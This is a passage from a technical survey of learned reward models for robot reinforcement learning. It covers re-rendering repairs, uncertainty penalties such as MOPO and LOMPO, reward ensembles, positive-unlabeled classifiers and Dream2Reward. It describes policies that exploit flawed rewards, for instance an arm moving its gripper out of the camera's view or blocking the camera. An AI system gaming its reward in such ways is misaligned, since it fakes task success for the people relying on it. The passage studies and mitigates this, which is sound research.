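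On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. On the first stacking placement, the average score of wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. The check gave no warning for either task, and training confirmed this result.

| Task | Reward | Success after training | Wrong-object failures after training |
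|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulator | Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| Drawer, simulator | Re-rendered Robometer | 31% | 16% |
| Drawer, real arm | Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Drawer, real arm | Re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Stacking, first placement | Re-rendered Robometer | 82% | 0% |

In simulation, the re-rendered reward did as well as ground truth on the drawer task, without needing success or failure labels. Two experiments show that the reset matters. When the program rendered the final states again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still grew on both tasks. When it gave a reward of 0 to any attempt that moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm, successes dropped from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all good attempts also nudge another drawer, so this rule punished them.

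Because the repair hides everything that happens to unnamed objects, a policy loses no reward by knocking one over. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, whether or not the task succeeded, still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as under ground truth. The repair also does not correct errors about the named object. In the cup example, the instruction names the cup, so the program would not move it, and the leaning cup would still receive a false reward.

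### Could a learned world model do the same?

Robometer has already been used in model-based training. Liang and colleagues combined it with DreamZero, a large model that predicts video along with robot commands, and report that success rose from 20% to 70%. Wang and colleagues used it to judge imagined videos. The wrong-object error could therefore arise in model-based training too. However, the repair requires a separate position for every object, a way to change one position without affecting the rest, and a renderer that turns the result into an image. A simulator has all three, but a learned model usually lacks them.

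A latent state such as DiWA's has no number dedicated to the upper drawer. A program could use the position decoder that Chandra and colleagues trained to read a drawer's position, but not to set it. The program could search for a nearby latent state that decodes to a closed upper drawer, but the search might also change the middle drawer, or end at a state that no real image produces.

Where such a decoder is accurate, it would be simpler for the program to use it directly and withhold the reward when an unnamed drawer has moved far and the named one has not. A generous limit, such as the 20 mm that defines a wrong-object failure, might avoid the problem that the 1 mm rule had with harmless nudges. Luo and colleagues did not test this version.

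With a video world model, another option is to edit the frames. If the camera is fixed, a program could copy the upper drawer from the first frame into the later ones. But during the pull, the arm covers part of that drawer and the gripper holds its handle. The program would have to separate the arm from the drawer and fill in what the arm had hidden, without changing the few pixels that show whether the middle drawer is open. An image-generation model might be able to do this, but it could add errors of its own.

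Even perfect editing would not fix the dynamics errors. Suppose the gripper pulls the upper drawer, but the world model predicts that the middle one opens, because that is what usually follows in its training data. Putting the upper drawer back changes nothing, and the frames still show a success. In CureWM's tests, models made similar errors, predicting success for commands that had failed. This problem could not arise in the simulator.

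So a learned world model could supply only part of the repair, and neither Luo and colleagues nor the developers of the two reward models tried it. Researchers could run a first test on recorded data by taking real attempts in which the robot moved the wrong object, editing the frames to put the object back, and scoring the edited attempts. If their average score fell below that of the attempts they compete with, and real successes kept their scores, the editing would have passed the same check as the simulator's version. Rewards based on the transition between two states would need no editing, but they would also have to pass this check.

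## Penalizing imagined reward where the model is uncertain

The re-rendering repair needs a simulator and an engineer who knows which objects the robot might wrongly move. Offline model-based training has an older defense that needs neither. At every step of an imagined rollout, the training program estimates how uncertain the model is and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the predicted reward:

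$$\tilde r=\hat r-\lambda u .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Most methods estimate $u$ from disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Networks initialized with different random parameters tend to disagree more where training data are scarce.

Whether the penalty helps against reward-head exploitation depends on what the ensemble predicts. In the main robot systems that use the penalty, the ensemble predicts the next state but not the reward.

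### When a doubtful success still pays

Suppose the policy can choose between three motions on the cup task. Setting the cup down carefully has a predicted reward of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Swinging the cup onto the tray, which few recordings show, has a predicted reward of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.50. Standing still has a predicted reward of 0 and an uncertainty of 0. All the numbers are invented.

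| $\lambda$ | Careful placement | Swinging the cup | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.30 | −4.05 | 0 |

Training favors the careful placement only when $\lambda$ is between 0.625 and 7. Swinging has the highest penalized reward below that range, and standing still has the highest above it.

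Sparse rewards make the penalty weight $\lambda$ harder to choose, because the arm receives the reward once but the penalty at every step. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, an uncertainty of 0.01 per step cancels a reward of 1 over 100 steps.

Now suppose the policy can also leave the cup leaning on the rim, and the reward head gives that state 0.95. If the motion is common in the recordings, its uncertainty might be 0.02. At $\lambda=1$, the leaning cup earns 0.93, compared with 0.60 for the careful placement. The penalty has widened the false success's lead from 0.25 to 0.33.

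### MOPO and its lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced the formula and derived it from a guarantee. Suppose $u$ is never smaller than the error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and the return still to come always lies between 0 and $c$. One wrong prediction can then change the expected return by at most $\gamma c u$. Subtracting that amount at every step, with $\lambda=\gamma c$, gives a lower bound on the real return:

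$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t-\lambda u_t)\Big].$$

Maximizing the right side therefore raises the return that the robot is guaranteed to achieve. The theory also shows that the trained policy's real return falls short of any other policy's by at most $2\lambda$ times the total discounted uncertainty that the other policy encounters in the model.

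The theoretical weight $\lambda$ can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a possible reward of 1 at every step, $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward. If the task gives a single reward of 1, $\lambda$ is only 0.99.

In practice nobody knows the model's true error, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with an estimate, $u$, and left $\lambda$ for the engineer to choose. Each network in their ensemble predicts the next state and the reward as a normal distribution, and $u$ is the largest spread any network predicts. This differs from disagreement between the networks, which reflects a lack of data, because a predicted spread mainly reflects noise in the data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, a 2024 comparison of dynamics models, notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this measure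 and that later researchers used others in the same method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents disagreement as the typical choice.

In simulated running and walking, the penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets compared with MBPO, the similar method without a penalty that MOPO builds on. On the twelfth, which mixed expert and mediocre hopping, the average score was 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, although the score without it varied greatly between runs.

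A penalized policy can still outperform the best behavior in its training data. In one test, the data showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. Under that reward, the best recorded attempt scored 1,809, the policy trained without a penalty scored 2,971, and the policy trained with one scored 4,017.

### Disagreement between latent predictions

An ensemble of networks that each predict whole camera images takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced LOMPO, which instead uses one encoder and an ensemble of latent transition models. Each training step updates one randomly chosen transition model, so it takes no more computation than training a single one. Because the models share an encoder, their predictions can be compared. The penalty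 is the variance, across the ensemble, of the log-probability that each model assigns to the next latent state.

The benefit on simulated manipulation tasks ranged from slight to decisive. The scores below run from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert.

| Task and recordings | Without penalty | With penalty | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, expert | 0.2 | 96.1 | 45.4 |
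| Turning a valve-like object, expert | 90.8 | 99.2 | 25.2 |
| Opening a door, medium and expert | 0.0 | 95.7 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door, expert only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The last row shows a limit of the penalty. The narrow expert data had too little variety for the world model to learn from, and a penalty cannot replace the predictions the model did not learn to make.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a policy for a real Franka arm to close a desk drawer, using 1,000 existing recordings, most of them exploration unrelated to the task. They trained a classifier on 200 hand-labeled images to distinguish an open drawer from a closed one, and used its predicted probability that the drawer was closed as the reward.

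In 25 trials, the arm hooked the handle and pushed the drawer 24 times but closed it completely only 19 times. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the classifier scored a slightly open drawer as closed. If so, the learned reward wrongly counted the other five pushes as successes. The version without a penalty never reached the right place on the handle.

This is a rare possible case of reward-head exploitation in a setup that combines a fixed dataset, a latent world model, a learned reward and a real arm. However, the drawer could also have stuck, or the arm could have stopped early. Running the classifier on the final images of those five trials would help determine whether the reward head was exploited.

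The suspected error is also one the penalty would miss. LOMPO has a single reward network, and it averages that network's output over the latent states the transition models predict to get the reward for an imagined step. If half the models predict a closed drawer and half an open one, the average falls. But if they all correctly predict a slightly open drawer, the penalty is small because they agree, and the reward network's mistake remains in the average.

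*MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) kept this arrangement, with seven latent transition models and one reward network. The method continues training in the simulator after an offline phase, so its main results are only partly offline. In a simulated kitchen where the arm must operate four objects, the complete method reached success rates of 100% and 90.5% on two versions of the task. Removing either the penalty or the term for imitating successful recordings lowered both rates.

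The same paper tested whether disagreement predicts lost performance. During online practice, the researchers measured the ensemble's disagreement along an expert's commands and compared it with the gap between the expert's return and the policy's. The gap stayed below the theoretical limit, but only up to a freely chosen scale, which makes the test lenient.

### Uncertainty over a hundred steps

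An imagined rollout of one or a few steps stays close to the recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) extended the penalty to rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of robot motion. Its world model, RWM-U, processes the last 32 steps with one recurrent network, and five small heads each predict the next sensor readings, such as joint positions and body velocity. The variance between the five predicted means is the uncertainty for that step.

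At each step, the program feeds the average of the five predictions back as the next input, so the rollout follows a single trajectory. Disagreement grows along the rollout because errors in the averaged prediction accumulate and the heads predict from histories that look less and less like the recordings. MOPO-PPO, the accompanying training method, subtracts the penalty at each of the 100 steps and updates the policy with PPO.

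On ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the uncertainty closely followed the prediction error. Li and colleagues call the correlation strong but show only a plot, with no coefficient. Both quantities rise as a rollout gets longer, so they would correlate even if, at any given step, the uncertainty were no higher for inaccurate rollouts than for accurate ones. Comparing different rollouts at the same step would be a better test.

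The effect of $\lambda$ matched the cup example. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high imagined reward but fell, collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. At 2.0 or above, they stood still or barely moved. A value of 1.0 worked well. The useful range was therefore narrow, and choosing $\lambda$ by imagined reward alone would have favored values that were too low.

All the hardware results come from walking robots, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. ANYmal's normalized score on the real robot was 0.82 with a million simulated steps of data and 0.91 when real recordings replaced a fifth of those steps. It fell to 0.59 when real recordings made up 60% of the data. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of risky behavior and failures in the real data. Demonstrations of manipulation often lack these too.

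The only manipulation result from Li and colleagues is a simulated reaching task, in which a Franka arm moves its end effector to a target pose. MOPO-PPO did well, but several other methods were competitive, and varied data largely prevented policies trained without a penalty from exploiting the model. Reaching also doesn't involve the grasps and contacts that cause most of the false successes described so far. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first successful deployment of offline model-based reinforcement learning on physical hardware, although a robot trained with LOMPO had closed a real drawer five years earlier.

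### What the ensemble leaves out

The four methods differ in how much of the reward their uncertainty covers.

| Method | What the ensemble predicts | Where the reward comes from | Does $u$ include reward uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Next state and reward | The same networks | Yes, as one part of a combined spread |
| LOMPO | Next latent state | One learned network | No |
| MOTO | Next latent state | One learned network | No |
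| RWM-U | Next sensor readings | Formulas, in the walking tasks | No learned reward to cover |

RWM-U avoids the problem for walking because it calculates reward from quantities the world model predicts, such as body velocity, joint torque and unwanted contacts. A wrong reward then comes from a wrong prediction, which disagreement between predictions can reveal. A similar formula for a cup on a tray would require the world model to predict the cup's position as well.

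For LOMPO and MOTO, the lower bound no longer holds as it stands. The guarantee in *MOPO* assumes that the true reward is known. Replacing $r$ with the reward head's prediction $\hat r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(\hat r_t-\lambda u_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(\hat r_t-r_t)\Big].$$

The last term is the reward term from the gap between imagined and real return, and the training program cannot compute it. If the dynamics model is perfect but the reward head assigns a reward of 0.9 to a leaning cup, the penalized return indicates a return of at least 0.9 when the real return is 0.

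Yu and colleagues point out that the guarantee can be restored by treating the reward as one more entry in the next state and requiring $u$ to cover errors in both. Their implementation predicts both together, but the combined spread can hide uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a state has 100 entries, each with a predicted spread of 0.1. Combined as the square root of the summed squares, these give a total of 1.0. Raising the reward's spread from 0 to 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, increases the total only to 1.12. A separate penalty for reward uncertainty would avoid this dilution.

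### Reward heads that agree on the wrong answer

The natural extension is to train several reward heads and penalize their disagreement, as Khassanov proposed for AntMaze. For $K$ heads with predictions $\hat r_i$ and average $\bar r$, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_i(\hat r_i-r)^2=(\bar r-r)^2+\frac1K\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2 .$$

Disagreement measures only the second part. Suppose five heads assign a leaning cup rewards of 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, and the true reward is 0. The mean squared error is 0.8838, and their shared error accounts for 0.8836 of it. Their standard deviation is 0.014, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 66 to cancel the false reward. At that weight, a real success from an unusual angle, with an average score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, would receive a penalized reward of about −2.4.

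Reward heads trained on the same labels tend to agree, even when they are wrong. If the gripper's position is enough to fit the labels, as it could be in DiWA's drawer demonstrations, all five heads may learn to rely on it, because different random starting values do not change which cue is easiest to learn. If someone labeled a slightly open drawer as closed, all five learn that mistake. Extra heads also cannot recover a difference that the encoder has discarded.

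Training each head on a different random sample of the labels helps only if the labels contain the failure, because otherwise every sample lacks it. The usual sample, drawn with replacement, omits any given example about 37% of the time. With five heads and one correctly labeled leaning cup, there is an 89% chance that some samples include the cup and others do not, which could lead the heads to predict different rewards for it.

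Reward models developed by different teams can also share an error. Robometer and RoboReward both ranked the wrong drawer higher when the instruction named the top drawer. Averaging their rewards, or penalizing the difference between them, would not have reliably corrected that ranking.

Optimization also makes agreement among the reward heads weaker evidence that the predicted reward is correct. Training favors motions with a high predicted reward and a low penalty, so it moves the policy away from errors on which the heads differ and toward errors they share.

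A reward ensemble should work better on latent states that no camera image produces. The labels do not determine the heads' outputs there, so the heads are more likely to disagree, much as value networks do in the edge-of-reach problem. Researchers could measure both effects by collecting the trained policy's false successes and checking whether the heads disagree more on them than on its real successes. The published results for LOMPO, MOTO and RWM-U cannot show this, because those methods have one reward network or none.

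### The cost of too much caution

A penalty strong enough to remove most errors also removes useful behavior. In one version of MOTO's kitchen task, for example, no recording completes the task for more than three of the four objects, so the highest reward in the data is 3. After offline training, the world model and reward network predicted an average reward of 3.63 for expert commands that completed all four. Treating every predicted reward above 3 as a hallucination would have discarded this correct prediction.

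The policy averaged 3.52 in its own imagined rollouts, but that success still needed checking. Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues conclude that the offline data were not enough to learn the dynamics adequately. They also warn that too much pessimism can stop a policy from generalizing beyond the data, especially when the recordings are poor or incomplete.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, argue that planning for the worst model in an ensemble is too conservative. To adjust the pessimism more finely, their method, PhyB, selects the few models that predict the lowest future value and averages them, giving the lowest the most weight. If three models predict values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a moderate setting might use 0.33, between the minimum and the plain average of 0.5. PhyB's networks predict the reward along with the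 next state, but the method ranks the models by the value of the next state, so disagreement about the immediate reward does not affect which models it selects.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, go further and argue against uncertainty penalties altogether. In their view, such penalties keep a policy safe by sacrificing the generalization that makes a learned model useful. Their method, PSPO, trains ten dynamics models and gives each a weight

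$$P(T)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta F(T)} ,$$

where $F(T)$ measures how badly the predictions of model $T$ fit the current value estimates. Imagined transitions come from models drawn according to these weights. PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 simulated locomotion datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competitor and 65.1 for MOReL, an early method that ends a rollout where uncertainty is too high.

The results support the claim that offline training can do well without an explicit uncertainty penalty, but PSPO still penalizes departures from a reference policy based on the recorded behavior. Removing this term lowered scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the dataset. PSPO's predicted returns also stayed above the real ones throughout training. Lin, Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is free of pessimism, and real performance did keep improving. However, the overestimation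 means that an engineer cannot treat the predicted return as a safe estimate, which MOPO's lower bound was meant to provide.

The dispute does not address the main problem for a robot arm with a learned success signal. PSPO's experiments cover simulated locomotion and a currency-trading task. All ten models share one reward function, so reweighting them cannot lower the score of a leaning cup. Reweighting might even reinforce the mistake, because value estimates inflated by a false reward could give more weight to the dynamics models that lead to that reward.

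## Correcting the reward model with new labels, unlabeled data and transition scores

Changing the reward head itself can correct errors that an uncertainty penalty leaves in place. Robotics researchers were doing this several years before policies were trained in large world models.

### Sketching a reward curve

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a real Sawyer arm using more than 400 hours of archived recordings. For each new task, a person watched a few recordings and drew a curve that rose and fell with the robot's progress. A curve in the top band of the chart meant the task was complete. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

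People agreed on which moments of an attempt were better but not on the overall scale, so the reward model learned partly from comparisons. If frame $x$ has a sketched value more than 0.2 above that of frame $y$ from the same attempt, the ranking loss is

$$\max\{0,\;0.1-(\hat r(x)-\hat r(y))\},$$

which is zero once $x$ scores at least 0.1 higher. A second loss, with ten times the weight, pushes scores to at least 0.9 on successful frames and to at most 0.7 on the others. The ranking loss never compares two attempts. If a cup leans on the rim in one recording and stands on the tray in another, only the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 separate them.

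The reward model then scored the whole archive, and the team trained a policy on the scored recordings without a world model. In early rounds, policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high predicted rewards for undesired behavior. To fix a delusion, a person sketched reward curves for some of the attempts that showed it, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. Two or three rounds were typically enough.

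On a stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The final policies lifted the block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. With objects they had not seen in training, the rates were 50% and 40%. Each rate comes from ten starting positions. The team sketched 1,201 attempts for the stacking task, about 3% of the roughly 38,000 in that dataset.

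Adding new labels to exploited motions is the most direct way to correct the reward model, but the experiment does not isolate their effect because each round also added robot data and a newly trained policy. The paper also does not report how many false successes occurred before and after relabeling. The method requires running the arm between rounds, so it is not strictly offline.

Some recent systems replace the human annotator. *PROVE* (2026) trained a judge for mobile robots on 32,500 attempts labeled by a separate automated procedure, with no human labels as targets. The procedure counts any condition it cannot confirm as unmet, so its errors tend to be missed successes, which are less harmful here than false positives. The judge can still learn any false positives the procedure produces.

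### Why a policy's attempts are not all failures

A shortcut is to label every demonstration as a success and every attempt by the policy as a failure. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) works roughly this way. It trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts and rewards the policy for attempts that look like demonstrations.

Xu and Denil explain why the shortcut fails as the policy improves. Once some attempts succeed, a cup standing on the tray is labeled "success" in a demonstration and "failure" in an attempt. The classifier can fit both labels only by relying on something irrelevant, such as the lighting. In a simulated lifting task, GAIL's classifier still recognized the demonstrations it had trained on but fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. Such a classifier gives low rewards whatever the robot does.

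Positive-unlabeled learning treats the attempts as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. Write $L_1(P)$ for the average cross-entropy loss on the demonstrations when their label is "success", and $L_0(P)$ for the loss on the same demonstrations when their label is "failure". $L_0(U)$ is the loss on the unlabeled attempts when all of them count as failures. The classifier minimizes

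$$\eta L_1(P)+\max\{-\beta,\;L_0(U)-\eta L_0(P)\}.$$

The difference $L_0(U)-\eta L_0(P)$ estimates the loss on the real failures alone. Suppose 60 of 100 unlabeled attempts succeed, and the classifier gives 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure. Counting all 100 as failures produces an average loss of 1.424, and the successes contribute 1.382 of it. The demonstrations are successes too, so $\eta L_0(P)$ is 0.6 × 2.303, also 1.382. Subtracting it leaves 0.042, which is the contribution of the 40 real failures.

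A large network can memorize the demonstrations and push this difference below zero, although a true loss cannot be negative. The maximum prevents the network from reducing its training loss this way, and $\beta$, which is zero or slightly larger, allows for random variation between training batches.

The weak point is $\eta$, which is not known in advance. Xu and Denil chose it by search and used values from 0.25 to 0.7, depending on the task and method. When $\eta$ was too low, the classifier labeled nearly everything a failure, and when it was too high, nearly everything a success. The correct value also rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. Choosing $\eta$ on a real robot by testing the resulting policies would require the trials that offline training is supposed to avoid.

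The loss also does not determine which attempts are successes. If $\eta$ is too high, the classifier will probably first accept the failures that look most like successes, such as a leaning cup.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* tested the loss on fixed datasets of 8,000 simulated attempts per manipulation task, of which 161 to 298 were demonstrations. The policies again trained without a world model. Each return below is the number of time steps, out of 400, at which the task was solved.

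| Treatment of the unlabeled attempts | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 throughout, no classifier | 58 | 208 |
| Counted as failures when training the classifier | 173 | 232 |
| Positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards, for comparison | 312 | 300 |

The second and third rows differ only in the loss, so the gains of 41 and 25 steps are good evidence that the new loss helps on these two tasks. The researchers used $\eta=0.5$ throughout, although only about a quarter of the attempts were successful, so a rough value was good enough here. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the same type of loss and also warns that counting unlabeled data as negative introduces a systematic bias.

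### Withholding reward in unfamiliar states

GAIL's classifier eventually gives too little reward. Xu and Denil also studied reward models trained on labeled recordings, which gave too much, and they show motions that exploited this. In the lifting task, a simulated Jaco arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, yet the predicted reward stayed high. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of every object. These errors came only from the reward model, because the arm moved in an ordinary simulator.

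Taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble of reward models as the reward did not solve the problem. A simulated walker trained this way first improved and then deteriorated, as one would expect if the models shared an error.

The successful repair adds a second classifier $D$, which estimates whether a state resembles the labeled data. It trains with the positive-unlabeled loss, with the labeled states as positives and the policy's own experience as the unlabeled mixture. The reward becomes

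$$\hat r_D(s)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the lifting example, the reward now dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the picture. Policies trained this way did about as well on lifting as policies trained with the true reward, and they also learned the stacking task.

Because $D$ needs no success labels on new attempts, an offline project could in principle train it on imagined latent states. It would catch states that look unlike anything in the labeled data. But it might accept a leaning cup in full view in a familiar scene and reject a real success seen from a new angle.

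*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) gives failed attempts graded targets instead of zeros, with higher targets for failures whose representation in a world model is closer to a cluster of successes. These targets contain information about partial progress, but resemblance to success is a poor guide when a failure looks almost right. A leaning cup, for example, could receive one of the highest targets of all failures.

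### Scoring the change instead of the pose

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores how the scene changes over half a second. Its model learns only from successful demonstrations, including first-person videos of people handling objects, and needs no progress labels. It computes a score in five steps.

1. A frozen encoder converts the last four camera frames, taken a quarter of a second apart, into latent states.
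2. A generative network receives these states and the written instruction, and predicts the latent state half a second later in a successful attempt.
3. Subtracting the current latent state from this prediction gives the expected change $v$.
4. Once the half second has passed, the encoder converts the new camera frame, and subtracting the earlier latent state gives the observed change $u$.
5. The score compares $u$ and $v$ in direction and size.

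Direction enters through the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. With the published settings, the agreement in size is the smaller length divided by the larger, and the score is

$$m=\min\!\left(\frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|},\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\right),\qquad r=m\cos(u,v)-0.3\,(1-m).$$

The table applies the formula to six invented motions.

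| Observed change | Cosine | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as expected | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, half or twice the expected size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, a tenth of the expected size | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Expected size, at right angles to the expected change | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Expected size, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| No change although the network expects one | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

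Suppose the arm holds the cup against the rim. A success classifier that scores this pose at 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. If Dream2Reward's network predicts that the cup will tip upright, holding still scores −0.30 per step. If the network wrongly treats the pose as a finished task, it predicts almost no change, and the score stays near zero. Either way, the policy can't collect a steady reward by waiting.

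The motion leading into the pose can still receive a high score, because the last half second of a bad placement may differ little from that of a good one. If the changes over that half second are equal in size and 20 degrees apart in direction, the bad placement scores 0.94. Zhang and colleagues prove that a success outscores a failure with the same start and the same final progress value if the success's direction is closer to the expected one and both match the expected size equally well. The proof assumes the closer direction, and whether a trained network provides it is an empirical question.

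The formula could also reward a robot for moving in a loop. If the network always predicts the same forward change, two correct steps earn 2.00, and one jerk back over the whole distance loses only 0.65, because the move differs from the prediction in size as well as direction. The robot gains 1.35 and ends where it began. A reward defined as the change in a progress score avoids this, since gains and losses cancel over a loop. The training program also subtracts a fixed average from every score, which could make the loop more or less rewarding. Zhang and colleagues do not report this behavior in their experiments, but a long task with a policy that explores freely would be a harder test.

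### Comparisons with progress-based rewards

Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward's score with those of Robometer, which had favored the wrong drawer in the drawer experiment, and Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress step by step. On 400 real-robot attempts at four tasks, the AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures by average score was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. Dream2Reward reached 0.92 with direction alone or size alone, and 0.80 without the instruction.

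These figures are less informative than they look, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, whereas all 166 failures came from a policy. A scorer could therefore do well by recognizing human-operated motion, much as GAIL's classifier does. If it ranked every demonstration above every failure, it would need an AUROC of only 0.66 in separating the policy's 34 successes from the failures to reach 0.95 overall, and only 0.52 to reach 0.93. Separate results for those 34 successes would show how well each model judges a policy's own attempts.

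A comparison on recordings of 40 other tasks, where each attempt has a quality rating, avoids this problem. In low-rated attempts, Dream2Reward scored 74.5% of steps below the neutral level for the task, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine.

The evidence on reward hacking comes from policies trained from scratch in a simulator, each with one frozen reward model. On two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded nearly every time, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. Two measurements from the microwave task compare predicted reward with true success.

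| Measurement | Dream2Reward | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between rescaled reward and success rate, last quarter of training | 0.001 | 0.222 |
| True success among the fifth of saved policies with the highest reward | 100% | 0.5% |

The second row is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how the researchers rescaled the rewards. With Robo-Dopamine, choosing a policy by predicted reward would almost always have selected one that fails. However, the researchers did not rerun Robometer, the stronger competitor, in this experiment. Closing a door also mostly requires one push in one direction and has fewer near-misses that look like success than placing a cup.

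### Offline training on a real robot

The real-robot experiment used a fixed dataset for each of four tasks, with 50 human demonstrations and 50 attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. The tasks were putting a cucumber on a plate, inserting a package into a bag, placing a pressure cooker and vegetables, and removing a divider to take out food. A reward model scored every transition, and a value network learned from the scores. When the robot ran, the value network steered the imitation policy toward commands with higher estimated value.

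| Reward model | Successes in 200 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation policy alone | 34 | 17.0% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 56 | 28.0% |
| Dream2Reward | 69 | 34.5% |

Dream2Reward had the highest rate on all four tasks, from 18% with the pressure cooker to 56% with the cucumber. It clearly outperformed the imitation policy, but its lead over Robometer was 6.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.6, so that difference could be due to chance. It would also have been useful to test a value network trained only on whether each attempt succeeded, because people had already labeled those outcomes.

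This experiment did not use a world model to generate rollouts, so the policy could not search for imagined motions that receive too high a score. With a world model, both the observed and expected changes would be predictions, the first from the world model and the second from the reward model. Both models may have learned mainly from successes. If the world model falsely predicted a lift, as in the CureWM tests, the predicted change would closely match the expected one and earn a high score. Dream2Reward corrects some reward errors, but it could reinforce a dynamics error that both models share.

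### A valid route that the demonstrations lack

Dream2Reward starts its generative network from the same random noise every time, so it predicts one expected change for each situation. This can penalize a good motion that differs from the demonstrations. For example, if the cup goes left around a bottle in the demonstrations but a policy learns to take it around the right, a step whose change points 60 degrees away from the predicted change scores 0.5 instead of 1. A step more than 90 degrees away scores below zero. A classifier that checks only the final state would reward both routes equally.

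Speed has a similar effect. An arm that moves in the expected direction at a quarter of the expected speed scores 0.025 per step, so a slow, careful approach scores almost nothing in total, even with four times as many steps.

The penalty may not last for the whole route, because the network receives the recent frames. Once they show the cup to the right of the bottle, it may predict that the arm will continue on that side. In the closest published evidence, a gripper missed an object and tried again, and the score fell at the miss and rose during the recovery. This is a single selected example, and retrying the same grasp is a smaller departure than taking a new route.

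Methods with a narrower reference probably have more difficulty with unfamiliar routes. *RARM* (2026) measures progress along a single demonstration and rewards only confident forward movement, so such a route might earn nothing until it rejoins the demonstration.

Researchers could test Dream2Reward by recording successful attempts along unusual routes and comparing their scores with those of ordinary failures. If the method drew several predictions from different noise and scored each attempt against the nearest one, it would accept more routes, but a bad motion would also be more likely to match one of the predictions.

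### Comparing imagined rollouts

Bhamidipaty and colleagues correct the dynamics model instead of the reward. In their method, RENEW, a person compares two rollouts and chooses the more physically plausible one. The method relies on people being able to recognize when an object passes through a wall, even if they could not demonstrate the task.

The wording of the question put to labelers matters. In one illustration, a maze agent reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, while a feasible route takes seven. Someone asked which performance is better may pick the shortcut, and that label would reinforce the model's error.

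The correction starts from the log-probability that the dynamics model $\hat T$ assigns to a rollout $\sigma$,

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of choices between two options, converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$:

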